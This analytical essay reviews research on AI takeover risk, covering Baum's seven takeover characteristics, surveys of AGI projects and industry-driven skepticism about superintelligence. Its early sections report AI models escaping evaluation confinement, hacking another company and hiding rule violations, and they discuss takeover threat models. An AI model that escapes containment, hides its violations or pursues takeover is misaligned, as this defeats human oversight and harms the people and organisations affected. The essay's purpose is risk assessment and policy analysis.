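- Technology research (C5): it can invent technologies that give it power over humans. LLMs helped chemists and biologists, with some embarrassments. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it produced false science.
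- Economic productivity (C6): it can earn resources or make human workers unnecessary. LLMs made some workers more productive, especially the less skilled, but the companies that sold them were losing a lot of money.
- Dangerous goals (C7): it pursues something that would lead to takeover and catastrophe. A system that only wanted to predict text could, in principle, do so better with the whole world's computers. But an LLM might have no notion of a world outside its text to take over.

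Baum judged that LLMs were probably far from being able to take over, mainly because they planned poorly. He did not rule it out, because researchers might have missed some abilities, the list might be wrong, or the models might be hiding what they could do.

This judgment applied to the models of 2023 and early 2024. Baum now says on his website that they "fell short across all seven", but in the article he found gaps in the first six and left the seventh, dangerous goals, open. He also doubted that a system capable of takeover would have harmless goals, because the awareness of the world it needs for takeover might make its goals dangerous. If so, P_T and P_K would rise together.

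Baum sets no thresholds for the seven characteristics, such as how good a system must be at hacking or planning, partly because nobody knows and partly because a detailed list might help someone build a dangerous system. Without thresholds, it is hard to tell when a system has reached the level of a given characteristic that a takeover would require.

Baum thought the models of the time did not justify extreme measures. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium, with airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary, and Baum pointed out that this could increase the risk of nuclear war. He recommended watching the seven characteristics for warning signs, which might justify stopping research until developers had dealt with the danger.

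### The same seven in 2026

By that standard, there are now plenty of warning signs, including in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. According to *Foreign Policy*, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated attack that takes over a whole network, though with some limitations. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should worry about losing control of such a model, as well as about people misusing it.

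In 2024, Baum objected that people were directing the attacks. In July 2026, the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had escaped its confinement during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter blamed a misaligned model, not a person using one as a tool. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the incident "a warning shot".

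The newer evidence on social manipulation is weaker. Foreign Policy reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview broke rules and then tried to hide it in a few rare cases. Hiding a violation is a form of deception, but it is much easier than deceiving governments.

The evidence on technology research also looks very different. X-Risk Daily, a newsletter, lists an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The result is in geometry, not weapons research, but Baum's description of LLMs as tools that support human researchers no longer covers everything they do.

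Baum had said he would worry about intelligence amplification if LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are developing faster than humans can anticipate. His remark is about the pace of progress and does not settle how much of the research the models do themselves.

Planning is harder to judge. Mythos Preview escaped from a contained digital environment, though it had been told to try, and taking over a simulated network requires more foresight than writing a reversible sentence. But a takeover would require a long series of steps against people trying to stop it. If a system had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps and couldn't retry any of them, the plan would work about once in 1,000 attempts. The example is hypothetical and illustrates why reliability matters.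 It isn't a forecast, because a system that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better.

Baum's doubts about the business of selling LLMs now look mistaken. X-Risk Daily also lists Anthropic's filing to go public, after the company raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. Investors clearly expect these models to earn a lot of money, but an economy that no longer needed people would require much more than profitable models.

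Baum raised the hopeful possibility that LLMs would lack dangerous goals because they do not understand the world outside their text. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on this, since the model got out of its test and into another company's computers, though that is still far from wanting to rule the world.

The incident looks like Goertzel's sordid stumble, since the model misbehaved and people found out. That seems to support the 90% weight that Baum and colleagues gave his argument, although people only learn about the deceptions they catch. CNAS quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who warns that incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. Mythos Preview also tried to hide what it had done, which is closer to what Bostrom feared.

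In Baum's equation, the advances in hacking and research raise P_T, and the Hugging Face incident makes it harder to assume that P_K is low. None of this shows that P_T is high, because a takeover might require all six abilities at once, and nobody knows how much of each it would need. But Baum's low estimate was for the models of 2024 and may not apply to later models.

### Bags of heuristics

Baum returned to the subject again in April 2025, writing that expert opinions diverged sharply and that he leaned towards skepticism because of the "bags of heuristics" theory. According to this theory, an LLM is a huge collection of rules of thumb without a general understanding behind them. A model might answer a multiplication problem by combining one rule for the last digit with another for the rough size of the answer, without actually multiplying. Such a system could do well on familiar problems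 but fail on new ones, which would seriously hinder an attempt to take over the world.

In April 2026 Baum called the past year's progress in AI mixed and set out a strategy that allowed for difficult US politics. In July he wrote about the recent cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. He still says on his website that an imminent takeover is unlikely but that there is "some worrying uncertainty".

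Later events support Baum's conclusion better than his reasons for it. No takeover has happened, though a few years without one are weak evidence about a rare event. But in 2024 Baum relied partly on what he called "seemingly fundamental limitations" of deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, and mentioned a projection that high-quality training text would run out by 2026. The models have kept improving. The Erdős result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on rules of thumb severely limits what LLMs can do. The theory may still be right about how the models work inside. If so, a large enough bag of heuristics can settle a famous conjecture, and it might be able to do other things that Baum didn't expect.

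To his credit, he wrote in 2024 that other well-informed analysts would disagree with him, and he gave a nontrivial chance of being right to those who believe in scaling, who expect larger models to keep becoming more capable.

### What the tree adds when its numbers are guesses

If the probabilities entered into a fault tree are guesses, the result is also a guess, and according to Axios there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Asking more experts is of limited help. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as usual. But "catastrophic" can mean $100 billion in damage, which is far milder than anything in ASI-PATH, and a single probability for a whole risk does not show which step towards it the experts doubt.

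The tree is better at that. It traced most of the gap between Bostrom and Goertzel to two questions about values, and it showed that nobody knows whether one safety measure is enough. EleutherAI, an AI research group, argues that even simple models can identify which interventions affect the outcome. This is only partly true of ASI-PATH. It multiplies the probabilities of six conditions, so halving any one of them has the same effect, and the tree alone cannot show where to spend money. That also requires estimating how much a given sum would change each probability, and those estimates would be guesses too.

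The larger problem is that the tree may no longer describe the right danger. A single seed AI that somebody switches on is a poor model of AI development in 2026, when thousands of people and their AI systems improve a series of models together and sell access to them along the way. ASI-PATH does cover part of this. It includes a slow takeoff in which humans can intervene, and one of its possible seeds is a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than humans at most things but good at coding and AI research. That was a fair anticipation of today's coding agents. But Barrett and Baum's proposed review boards would judge particular research projects, and when improvement is gradual, it is much harder to tell which project is dangerous. Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development would suit gradual improvement better.

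Gradual takeover also fits the tree badly, because people can hand over control willingly without any failure of containment. A takeover doesn't require a disobedient machine either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, and notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. ASI-PATH includes a rogue developer who tampers with a superintelligence's goals, but not plotters who replace those battalions with obedient machines that fall short of superintelligence.

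## Counting and classifying the projects that aim at AGI

One condition in ASI-PATH is that somebody builds a seed AI, and GCRI also tried to find out who was working on one. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 research and development projects that aimed at AGI, across 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and listed 72 projects across 37 countries. Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of a few notable projects. GCRI tried to list every active project and record what a regulator would want to know, such as who ran it, where, and what they said about safety.

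The number of projects matters if they are racing. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which a team can reach AGI sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as more teams join, as each team cares more about its own AGI winning, and as the teams become more evenly matched.

### How a project got onto the list

Both surveys used only openly published information. For the second, Fitzgerald and colleagues started with the 45 projects from the first. They read the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, checked eleven technical surveys, and ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. They also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, neither of which Baum had searched. Readers of the first survey suggested a few more projects. The team searched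 in English and did most of the work between June and September 2020.

To be listed, a project had to call itself an AGI project or be trying to build something that would count as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, including a computer simulation of a whole brain. There also had to be evidence of activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or an updated website. Uber AI Labs therefore counted as active in 2020, although Uber had just shut it down.

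Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They explained that there were far too many such projects to examine one by one, and that including them would have produced the unremarkable finding that a lot of people were doing deep learning. They knew that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

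The boundary was hard to draw consistently. The list included Tencent's AI laboratory because the company had said its game-playing program would bring it closer to AGI, although the laboratory's website did not mention AGI as a research interest. Google Brain's researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind, but the list excluded Google Brain because most of its work was on narrower AI.

A separate appendix lists 39 projects that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, including a checkers program and a code library for handling dates and times. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that "AGI" had become a valuable label even for people who were not building it.

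### Seven things to record about each project

For each project on the list, Fitzgerald and colleagues read what they could find and turned it into categories, a procedure social scientists call coding. They used these rules:

- Institution: a university, government body, nonprofit, private company or public company, or none of these. A project could have two.
- Code: open if anyone could download at least some of the AGI code, restricted if the project gave it out on request.
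- Military ties: yes for any connection at all, including a grant for basic research. A project counted as having none only if it said so.
- Country: one lead country, where the leadership sat, plus any partner countries.
- Goals: only what the project or its team explicitly said. A company selling software did not count as pursuing profit unless it said that profit was a goal.
- Safety: active if the project had efforts dedicated to AGI safety, moderate if it only acknowledged the problem, dismissive if it called the concern misguided.
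- Size: from small, with about five full-time people or fewer, to large, with about 50 or more. Funding, publications and other signs could move a project up or down.

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, shows how the classification worked. It was part of a public company, had published some code, and had its leadership in Britain and offices in Canada, France and the United States. Its goal was classified as humanitarian because it said it wanted to help humanity with problems such as climate change. It was large, and it was classified as active on safety because it collaborated with OpenAI on long-term safety. Its military ties were listed as unspecified because Google had many American defense contracts but none seemed to involve DeepMind.

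Because the rules had changed a little since 2017, Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the original 45 projects. They also put together a fuller list for 2017, adding projects that the first search had missed. The table therefore has two columns for that year:

| | 2017, original list | 2017, fuller list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| **Institution:** private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
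| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Code:** open | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| On request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Not available | 17 | 35 | 34 |
| **Military ties:** yes | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unspecified | 33 | 58 | 61 |
| **Goals:** benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
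| Benefit advanced beings, such as the AGI itself | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| **Safety:** active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| **Size:** small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
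| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Countries:** leading a project | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| With any presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |

(Some projects had two institutions or several goals, so those rows can add up to more than the total.)

In 2020 the United States led 32 of the projects, China five and Britain four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each. Almost none were in Africa or Latin America.

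The rows on goals and safety are the least reliable. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although companies ran 45 of them, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the real number was probably higher. The projects classified as "active" on safety varied widely. They included OpenAI, which had safe AGI as part of its mission, and Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company whose website described its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. Mauhn, a Belgian company that advertised a focus on ethics and safety, was classified as only moderate. The appendices give the evidence for each judgment, so a reader who disagrees can reclassify a project and recount.

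### Why 45 became 72

Nearly all of the 60% rise from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from better searching. Of the original 45 projects, 33 were still active in 2020. The second survey added 39, but only 15 of those were new. The other 24 had already been running in 2017, and Baum had missed them. Counting the missed projects, plus one that had since closed, brings the 2017 total to 70, so the real increase was two projects.

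The new search methods account for 26 of the 39 additions: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. If Fitzgerald and colleagues had used only Baum's methods, they would have found 46 projects, one more than he did.

The counts of 70 projects for 2017 and 72 for 2020 are probably both too low. Six of the 70 had no public presence in 2017, and only later did their websites reveal that they had already started. If about as many were undetected in 2020, the true figure for that year was nearer 78. The 2017 count probably also omits projects that closed before anyone noticed them, since these are hard to find afterwards. About 27% of Baum's original 45 had closed by 2020. If the projects he missed closed at the same rate, about nine of them should have closed, but the second survey found only one. Adding the other eight brings the 2017 figure to 78 too. This correction is rough,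 but it supports the conclusion that the field had hardly grown by this measure.

The mix of projects changed somewhat between the fuller 2017 list and the 2020 list. Private companies rose from 32 to 39, and university projects fell from 21 to 15. More projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and slightly fewer had military ties or American leadership. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the decline in university projects mainly to the departure of their leaders. Stuart Shapiro, whose project at Buffalo had published since 1969, retired. Other leaders joined companies or moved to different AI projects.

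They offer two explanations for the rise in companies: growing interest in AI of every kind, and what Baum calls AGI profit–R&D synergy, in which long-term work towards AGI earns money in the short term. If that happens, companies will invest more in AGI and resist rules that slow them down. In 2020 they saw only hints of this synergy, but Anthropic's later valuation suggests the concept was well chosen.

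### Clusters, and what they were supposed to mean for policy

In 2017 Baum found that most projects fell into two groups. University projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, while corporate projects tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity and were more likely to work on safety. The 2020 survey found both groups again, along with a new group of small private companies that had a variety of goals and did not engage with safety. It also found a subgroup of American university projects with military funding, mostly for basic research.

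The contrast between companies and universities over safety is weaker than this suggests. In the 2020 entries, nine of the 42 purely corporate projects (21%) were active on safety, compared with four of the 13 purely academic ones (31%). Companies come out ahead, by 45% to 38%, only if one also counts projects that merely acknowledged the problem. With only 13 academic projects, a difference of one or two means very little, and Fitzgerald and colleagues' own coding does not support their conclusion that academic projects in particular had done relatively little about safety.

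A better-supported finding is that most of the projects, 38 of 72, had no visible engagement with safety. Some may have worked on safety without publishing anything, but few of the 38 had a commercial reason to hide it.

They drew several conclusions for policy. Universities could set up review boards for dangerous AGI research, like the boards that already review experiments on people. Because many projects were corporate, they needed corporate governance, meaning pressure from employees and shareholders as well as regulation. The United States and its allies hosted most of the projects, including all the larger ones, so a few governments could regulate most of the field. Open code made this harder, because anyone anywhere could continue the work. No government seemed to be pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, so governments would mostly be regulators. They added that a serious military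 program would probably be secret, so the lack of public evidence for one is only weak evidence that none exists.

They also thought a dangerous race might be avoidable. Many projects professed similar goals, and many shared people or parent organizations. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research, and Marcus Hutter, who led an AGI project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind.

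The evidence for cooperation between the United States and China was weaker. China was involved in nine projects, and the United States was also involved in six of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues described this relationship as "more cooperative than competitive". But four of the six belonged to companies with operations in both countries, such as Baidu, which had a laboratory in California, and Tencent, which had an office in Seattle. Chinese companies may open American offices simply to hire local staff. Ben Goertzel led the other two projects.

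### The 2020 list and today's developers

By May 2023, GovAI's *New Survey* could name three leading companies with the stated goal of building AGI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GCRI had listed the first two since 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so no survey in 2020 could have included it. Here is how the second survey treated those companies and some other prominent developers:

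| Developer | Treatment in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Listed: large, humanitarian, active on safety |
| DeepMind | Listed: large, humanitarian, active on safety |
| Microsoft | Listed: medium-large, seeks knowledge, safety unspecified |
| Facebook (now Meta) | Listed for one project, CommAI: medium, humanitarian, moderate on safety |
| Baidu, Tencent | Listed: small-medium, goals and safety unspecified |
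| Google Brain | Left out: not focused enough on AGI |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Apple | Left out: no sign of an AGI project |
| Anthropic | Did not exist until 2021 |
| xAI, DeepSeek | Did not exist until 2023 |

This is a respectable record for a search of public websites. Google Brain is the most serious omission. In 2017, researchers there and elsewhere in Google had introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. The survey left it out because it selected projects by what they said they were trying to build, which turned out to matter less than what they were actually building.

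Size was a useful clue to which projects would produce leading AI systems. Only four of the 72 projects were large: OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two both began in Lausanne, Switzerland, and tried to simulate brains. The European Commission had committed a billion dollars to the Human Brain Project over ten years, but neither brain project produced a leading AI system. In 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind were the only projects that were both large and active on safety.

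This is weak evidence, because it is easy to find a rule that fits two cases once the outcome is known. Safety engagement on its own predicted very little, since the other 16 active projects included a one-man effort in Ireland and a British nonprofit called Big Mother. Humanitarian goals predicted even less, because more than half the projects had them. The labels did not predict later conduct either. The Hugging Face incident came six years after OpenAI received the highest mark for safety, which showed that OpenAI worked on the problem, but nobody had tested how well it did so.

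Neither survey could show how fast a project was advancing. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, in June 2020, the month Fitzgerald and colleagues began collecting most of their data. Their entry on OpenAI doesn't mention GPT-3, but it does mention that Microsoft invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019 to develop AGI with Microsoft's cloud computing. Although the survey had no column for this investment, it may in hindsight be the most important fact in the document.

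### What a list of 72 equals left out

A count gives every project the same weight. The 2020 list has one entry for OpenAI and one for NDEYSS, a pseudonymous creator's GitHub project aimed at uploading minds into machines. The largest projects had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. Suppose the small projects had 2.5 people each, those in the next three size groups had 10, 22 and 40, and the large ones had 100. The four large projects would have had 37% of all the people, and the 30 small ones 7%. This probably overstates the small projects' share, since some large ones had well over 100 people.

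Even the number of people was a poor measure of what came to matter most. Many of the university projects were cognitive architectures, computer models of how the parts of a mind, such as memory, attention and learning, fit together. A professor with a few students can advance such a project by coming up with a better theory of the mind. Soar, now at the University of Michigan, dates from 1981. ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon, simulates human thinking, and dozens of institutions have collaborated on it. In 2011 Pei Wang of Temple University suggested that his reasoning system, NARS, might reach human-level AI by 2021.

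The leading systems instead came from deep learning and used more computing power than universities can afford. In reviewing earlier work on policy, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI could come from anywhere able to attract talent and "assemble modest computing resources". That may still be true of some undiscovered method, but it was wrong about the systems now closest to AGI, and the error affects most of the survey's inferences.

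In the race model, more teams mean more danger. If a competitive system required a billion dollars of computing, a hypothetical figure, hobbyists would not be in the race, and the model should count only the few developers who could pay. Those developers may also be closely matched, which the model treats as dangerous. Counting all 72 listed projects, most of them tiny, therefore overstates the risk from the number of teams and can obscure the risk from close competition among the few developers able to compete.

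The worry about open code also changes, because few of the people who can download a training program can afford to run it at full scale. The greater risk is that a developer releases a finished model, since others can then use it without paying to train it. Neither survey separately recorded whether projects released their models. The 2020 survey counted OpenAI as open because some of its code was online, although OpenAI kept the GPT-3 model private.

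Other inferences have held up well. Companies lead the field, governments act mainly as regulators and customers, and university review boards would miss nearly all the most capable systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues had noticed this trend, writing that the governance of academic projects might become fairly minor if their number kept falling. They also suggested that policymakers concentrate on the larger projects, which was good advice but somewhat inconsistent with the effort to find every small one.

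They were also open about the main gap. They wrote that a project's capability mattered more than its size, but that information about computing power, funding and talent was often not public. They warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look "substantially different from the picture painted in this paper", and they called for research on whether it could. This was the right question, and it is hard to blame anyone for not settling it in 2020. But their main finding, that little had changed since 2017, was true only of the field as they had defined it, and a great deal had changed in the part they left out.

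The small projects may still deserve some attention. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that an underfunded group might get lucky. If someone finds a way to build AGI cheaply, listing so many projects will seem much more worthwhile than it does now.

### Later use, and who keeps count now

The surveys gave other researchers a source to cite other than speculation. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses how to tell when AGI is close enough for a crash program like the Manhattan Project, cites the first survey, Baum's from 2017. People have downloaded that survey more than 7,000 times from SSRN, a repository for working papers. That is a lot for a 99-page inventory, though downloads don't measure its effect on anyone's decisions.

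GCRI does not appear to have produced a third edition. In January 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence* page still featured the second, from 2020. Another edition would be a lot of work for an institute with one core staff member. It would also need a different design, because so many companies now say they are building AGI that including every deep learning project with that ambition would produce the long, unremarkable list the second survey was meant to avoid.

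Other organizations have taken over parts of the work, mostly by studying a few developers in depth. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade leading companies on their safety practices. In the summer 2025 edition, they graded seven companies and gave none higher than a C+. Such grades are more informative than the label "active". Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of notable models with estimates of the computing power used to train each one, which GCRI's surveys lacked. A lone programmer with a new idea would not appear in any of these sources, and GCRI's 2020 list, now six years old, still has no obvious replacement for finding such projects.

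## Doubt about superintelligence as a political tool

Only two of the 45 projects in GCRI's first survey dismissed worries about AGI. Baum thought the companies behind such projects might become more dismissive once they had large profits to protect. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), he argued that they could spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as cigarette makers had spread doubt about lung cancer. His argument has four steps:

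1. Industries have paid to spread doubt about the dangers of their products, and this has delayed regulation.
2. Companies that develop AI could have the same motive.
3. Doubt about superintelligence is easy to spread, because the subject is so uncertain and sincere doubters are plentiful.
4. Superintelligence skepticism could therefore become a political tool, and an effective one.

### The tobacco strategy

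Tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 to promote scientists whose views might help the industry. Studies had already linked smoking to cancer, though less conclusively than later ones, and the committee tried to make the matter look like an open debate. Its head, the geneticist C. C. Little, believed that cancer came from genetic weakness. Journalists, including Edward R. Murrow, helped by presenting both sides. The US government did not sue until 1999, and in 2006 a court found that nine companies and two trade groups had conspired to deceive the public.

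Other industries copied the method. According to Baum, ExxonMobil voiced far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents or its scientists' papers. The tuna industry spent $25 million on advertisements criticizing research on mercury in fish. Philippe Grandjean, one of the researchers, said this was more than all the mercury research grants he had received in his career.

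The second premise was partly a guess in 2018, since nobody knew how profitable AGI would be. But some of the largest technology companies already had AGI projects, and Baum thought they could afford campaigns as large as the tobacco industry's. He also saw reasons why the companies might not run such campaigns. The founders of Facebook and Google controlled most of the votes at their companies, so they could resist pressure from other shareholders. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found that they mostly held liberal views, although they opposed government regulation.

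Baum gave four reasons why such a campaign would work. The people who understand AI best often build it, as if tobacco agronomists were also the experts on cancer. Many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence without industry paying them to, partly because earlier hype had ended in funding cuts and "AI winters". Nobody can test superintelligence because it doesn't exist, whereas the core of climate science is simple physics. Some AI companies, such as Facebook and Google, also shape what people read.

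### Telling honest doubt from politicized doubt

Baum calls skepticism politicized when people voice it to achieve "some outcome other than an improved understanding of the topic at hand", and intellectual when they voice it to improve understanding. One remark can serve both purposes, and people may not know their own motives. A tobacco executive who sincerely believed that cigarettes were safe could still have engaged in politicized skepticism.

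In 2018 Baum judged that most skepticism about superintelligence was honest. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and they rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it. In his summary on GCRI's website, Baum writes that doubt about superintelligence is used politically far less than doubt about climate change.

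Baum did find hints of doubt being used as a political tool in three places. Some AI researchers seemed to want to protect their field's reputation and funding. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the danger in a way that suited his larger story of human progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company were also skeptical, and both had businesses to protect. In each case Baum inferred the motive and could not document it.

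Because motives are so hard to see, conduct is a better guide. Baum's examples suggest four warning signs:

- The speaker says one thing in public and another in private, as ExxonMobil did.
- The speaker hides who is paying. Grandjean lists the Citizens for Fire Safety Institute among the front groups for financial interests.
- The speaker attacks researchers personally instead of disputing their findings.
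- The conclusion comes first, and the speaker chooses the evidence to fit.

These signs are evidence about the speaker. The argument may still be right, whoever paid for it.

### Preventing false beliefs and correcting them

Five weeks later, Baum published a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He told readers of GCRI's *October Newsletter* that the first paper laid out the problem and the second was "all about solutions".

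Psychologists have found that people can keep a false belief after it has been corrected. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire, then learn that there were no such chemicals. They remember the correction when asked, yet still blame the chemicals when they retell the story. Human memory doesn't overwrite old information as a computer's does. People also cling to beliefs that protect their view of the world or of themselves, and a machine that might outperform them at everything threatens both views.

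Baum concludes that it is often better to stop misinformation before it spreads. GCRI's summary of the paper lists five ways to do this, which the paper explains with examples:

- Educate prominent people. Climate scientists have briefed television weather presenters, whom the public trusts on climate although their expertise is in short-term weather. Most AI researchers are in a similar position, since they don't specialize in superintelligence.
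- Make false claims costly to a person's reputation. Researchers once sent letters to randomly chosen US state legislators, warning them of the harm if fact checkers caught them in a falsehood. Those legislators then made fewer false statements.
- Put pressure on institutions. Google's employees had just pushed the company to give up Project Maven, a military AI project, and Baum thought employees could resist misinformation in the same way.
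- Draw journalists towards questions that really are open, such as what values an AI should have.
- Require accuracy by law. Baum expected little from this, because the tobacco case took ten years, including the appeal, and came after decades of deception.

For beliefs that have already spread, he recommends building expert consensus and publicizing it, and affirming the values of people who feel threatened by the facts. He also suggests warning people about false claims before they hear them, and explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. Detailed refutation has worked best in classrooms, but it needs an attentive audience. He warns that simply saying "X is false" can backfire by strengthening the memory of X. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing this effect, so correction may be less risky than he thought.

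The experiments show that correction is hard, but Baum admits that there is little research on prevention, so nobody knows whether it is any easier. The letters to legislators are encouraging, but they relied on fact checkers, who need established facts to check claims against.

### No consensus to deny

Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a company that denies it contradicts a known result. Few facts about superintelligence are established, and AI experts did not agree about it in 2018. Baum expected this to make doubt more durable, but it also makes bad faith harder to prove, because an honest expert could hold either view. A newspaper that gives climate skeptics equal space misleads its readers about the science, but equal space for both sides on superintelligence may accurately reflect what experts think.

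The tobacco debate in 1954 is a closer parallel than the climate debate today, because the evidence that smoking causes cancer was still incomplete. But cancer researchers could study patients and death rates, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

Baum's definition of misinformation adds to the difficulty because it includes researchers' honest mistakes. It covers claims that people present as true and that later turn out to be false, so one side of every factual dispute is spreading misinformation. Baum applies the definition to Bostrom's treacherous turn and Goertzel's sordid stumble, since only one of them can be right about a given AI system.

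Baum separates unsettled claims from those already clearly false, and his main example is clearly false. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI, although there were dozens, including one at his own university. Correcting him was fair. But Baum also suggests spreading the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", which targets Pinker himself and is uncomfortably close to the personal attacks Baum criticizes in other campaigns.

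Many skeptics are sincere, and Baum himself doubts that an AI takeover is imminent. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, expected AI to be disruptive with or without superintelligence, and credited human scientists with AI's much-publicized discoveries. The second point has held up poorly, given results like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but that error is not evidence of a hidden motive.

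Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more current skeptical position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend less on what it can do than on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

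Nothing in their public work fits the four warning signs. They argue under their own names, concede many points to the other side and examine specific claims. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used one such claim to argue for independent evaluation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also urge institutional reform, so they are not arguing for inaction. A lobbyist could still quote them to argue that new laws can wait. Baum foresaw this and advised honest skeptics to avoid speaking engagements where others would use their remarks as a political tool.

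Their critics can also question motives as well as arguments. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The writer admits to sharing that wish, then disputes the essay on its merits, which matters more. One could just as easily say that some people believe in superintelligence because it makes their work seem important. Baum comes close to making this point when he lists the motives of both believers and doubters.

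### The charge that companies sell fear

In 2018 Baum also considered the opposite tactic, in which AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their solar panels. Some observers already suspected companies of doing this.

The suspicion grew in 2023. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the investor Marc Andreessen replied to such warnings in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He also compared some of those who warned about it to bootleggers, who profited from Prohibition, because regulation could protect large AI companies from competitors. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's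 website (Schneier on Security, 2023) found business motives on several sides and urged lawmakers to look for the interests behind the arguments.

The companies' later proposals fit more than one explanation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a weekly news briefing from June 2026, reports that Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. In the same week, the company filed confidentially to go public. Warning that a product may become dangerously powerful can also be good advertising for it. But in February 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Those safeguards would bind Anthropic too. The donation alone doesn't settle whether the company is acting out of self-interest, because safety audits may be easier for a large company to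 pay for than for a small rival.

A proposal's details are more informative than its tone. OpenAI's policy blueprint, also from June 2026, would require the government to evaluate the most capable models, but the evaluators could not approve or block a release. One would expect this from Baum's comparison with polluters, although a person can sincerely accept the danger and still think licensing is a bad remedy.

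### Where the money went

Baum's main forecast was that AI companies would have a strong profit motive to play down the risks and avoid regulation. The part about avoiding regulation came true first. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest models. It argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules, but it did not claim that the risks were imaginary. The governor vetoed the bill a month later.

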